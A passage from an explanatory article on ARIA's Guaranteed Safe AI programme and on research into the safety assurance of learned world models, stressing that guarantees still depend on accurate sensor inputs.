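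ARIA attributes this change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of defending against cyberattacks, not to the sensor problem. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Still, the new focus suits what formal proofs do best. A firewall's specification can refer to the data packets it receives, and the proof can cover every possible packet, including those an attacker designs.

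Ammann still plans to extend the work to physical systems as the tools improve. One design combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and certifies their joint behaviour. The modelling language should also represent uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. This would suit sensor faults of unknown frequency, but the table for the braking car shows that allowing for such faults can quickly make it impossible to prove any guarantee.

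She also expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions as AI systems produce more of the proofs. The programme is therefore developing ways for people to find hidden assumptions and to check observations against the model during operation. This is the right focus for human attention, but a reviewer who reads that a sensor is accurate to within 2 m still needs evidence from the sensor.

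More recently, ARIA has announced £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A further call, for a small number of projects, runs in quarterly cycles, one of which closes on 31 October 2026. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call that year, so the programme may end without a large test of guarantees that depend on physical sensors.

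### Assurance for learned world models

Many researchers outside the GS AI programme build world models for a different purpose, to help robots plan. These models learn from data to predict the results of a robot's actions. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why accurate prediction is not enough to assure safety. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer also needs to know how the risk changes when visibility falls or a sensor degrades, and when the car should stop driving. Zou notes that today's models usually don't include these limits and assumptions.

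*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti et al., 2026) proposes a type of model that represents those conditions explicitly. The model describes the environment and the system's own state in a form that people can interpret and software can verify. In the driving example, it could link fog to the camera's detection range and then to a safe speed. This could make the sensor assumption much easier to find and question, but the car would still have to measure the fog.

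Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, acknowledge a gap in integrity between autonomous AI systems and conventional safety-critical systems, and look for ways to close it. They claim only that a combination of extensions to existing methods may go some way towards doing so.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which an AI agent learns a predictive model and builds a simpler symbolic version for a verifier to analyse. The agent would refine both as it gained experience, and would detect and correct departures from its specification. The proposal cites earlier methods that measure the error introduced by the simplification. These methods are useful, but they do not measure error in the original observations. If a rangefinder read 5 m too long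 throughout training, a learned model could predict all its future readings perfectly while overestimating every distance by 5 m.

In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) traces sensor errors from observation through memory, prediction and planning to action, and notes that they can persist when the model learns from its experience. A faulty vane on an airliner gives the flight computer bad readings only until a mechanic replaces it, but an AI system that has updated its world model with bad readings may remain wrong after the sensor is fixed.
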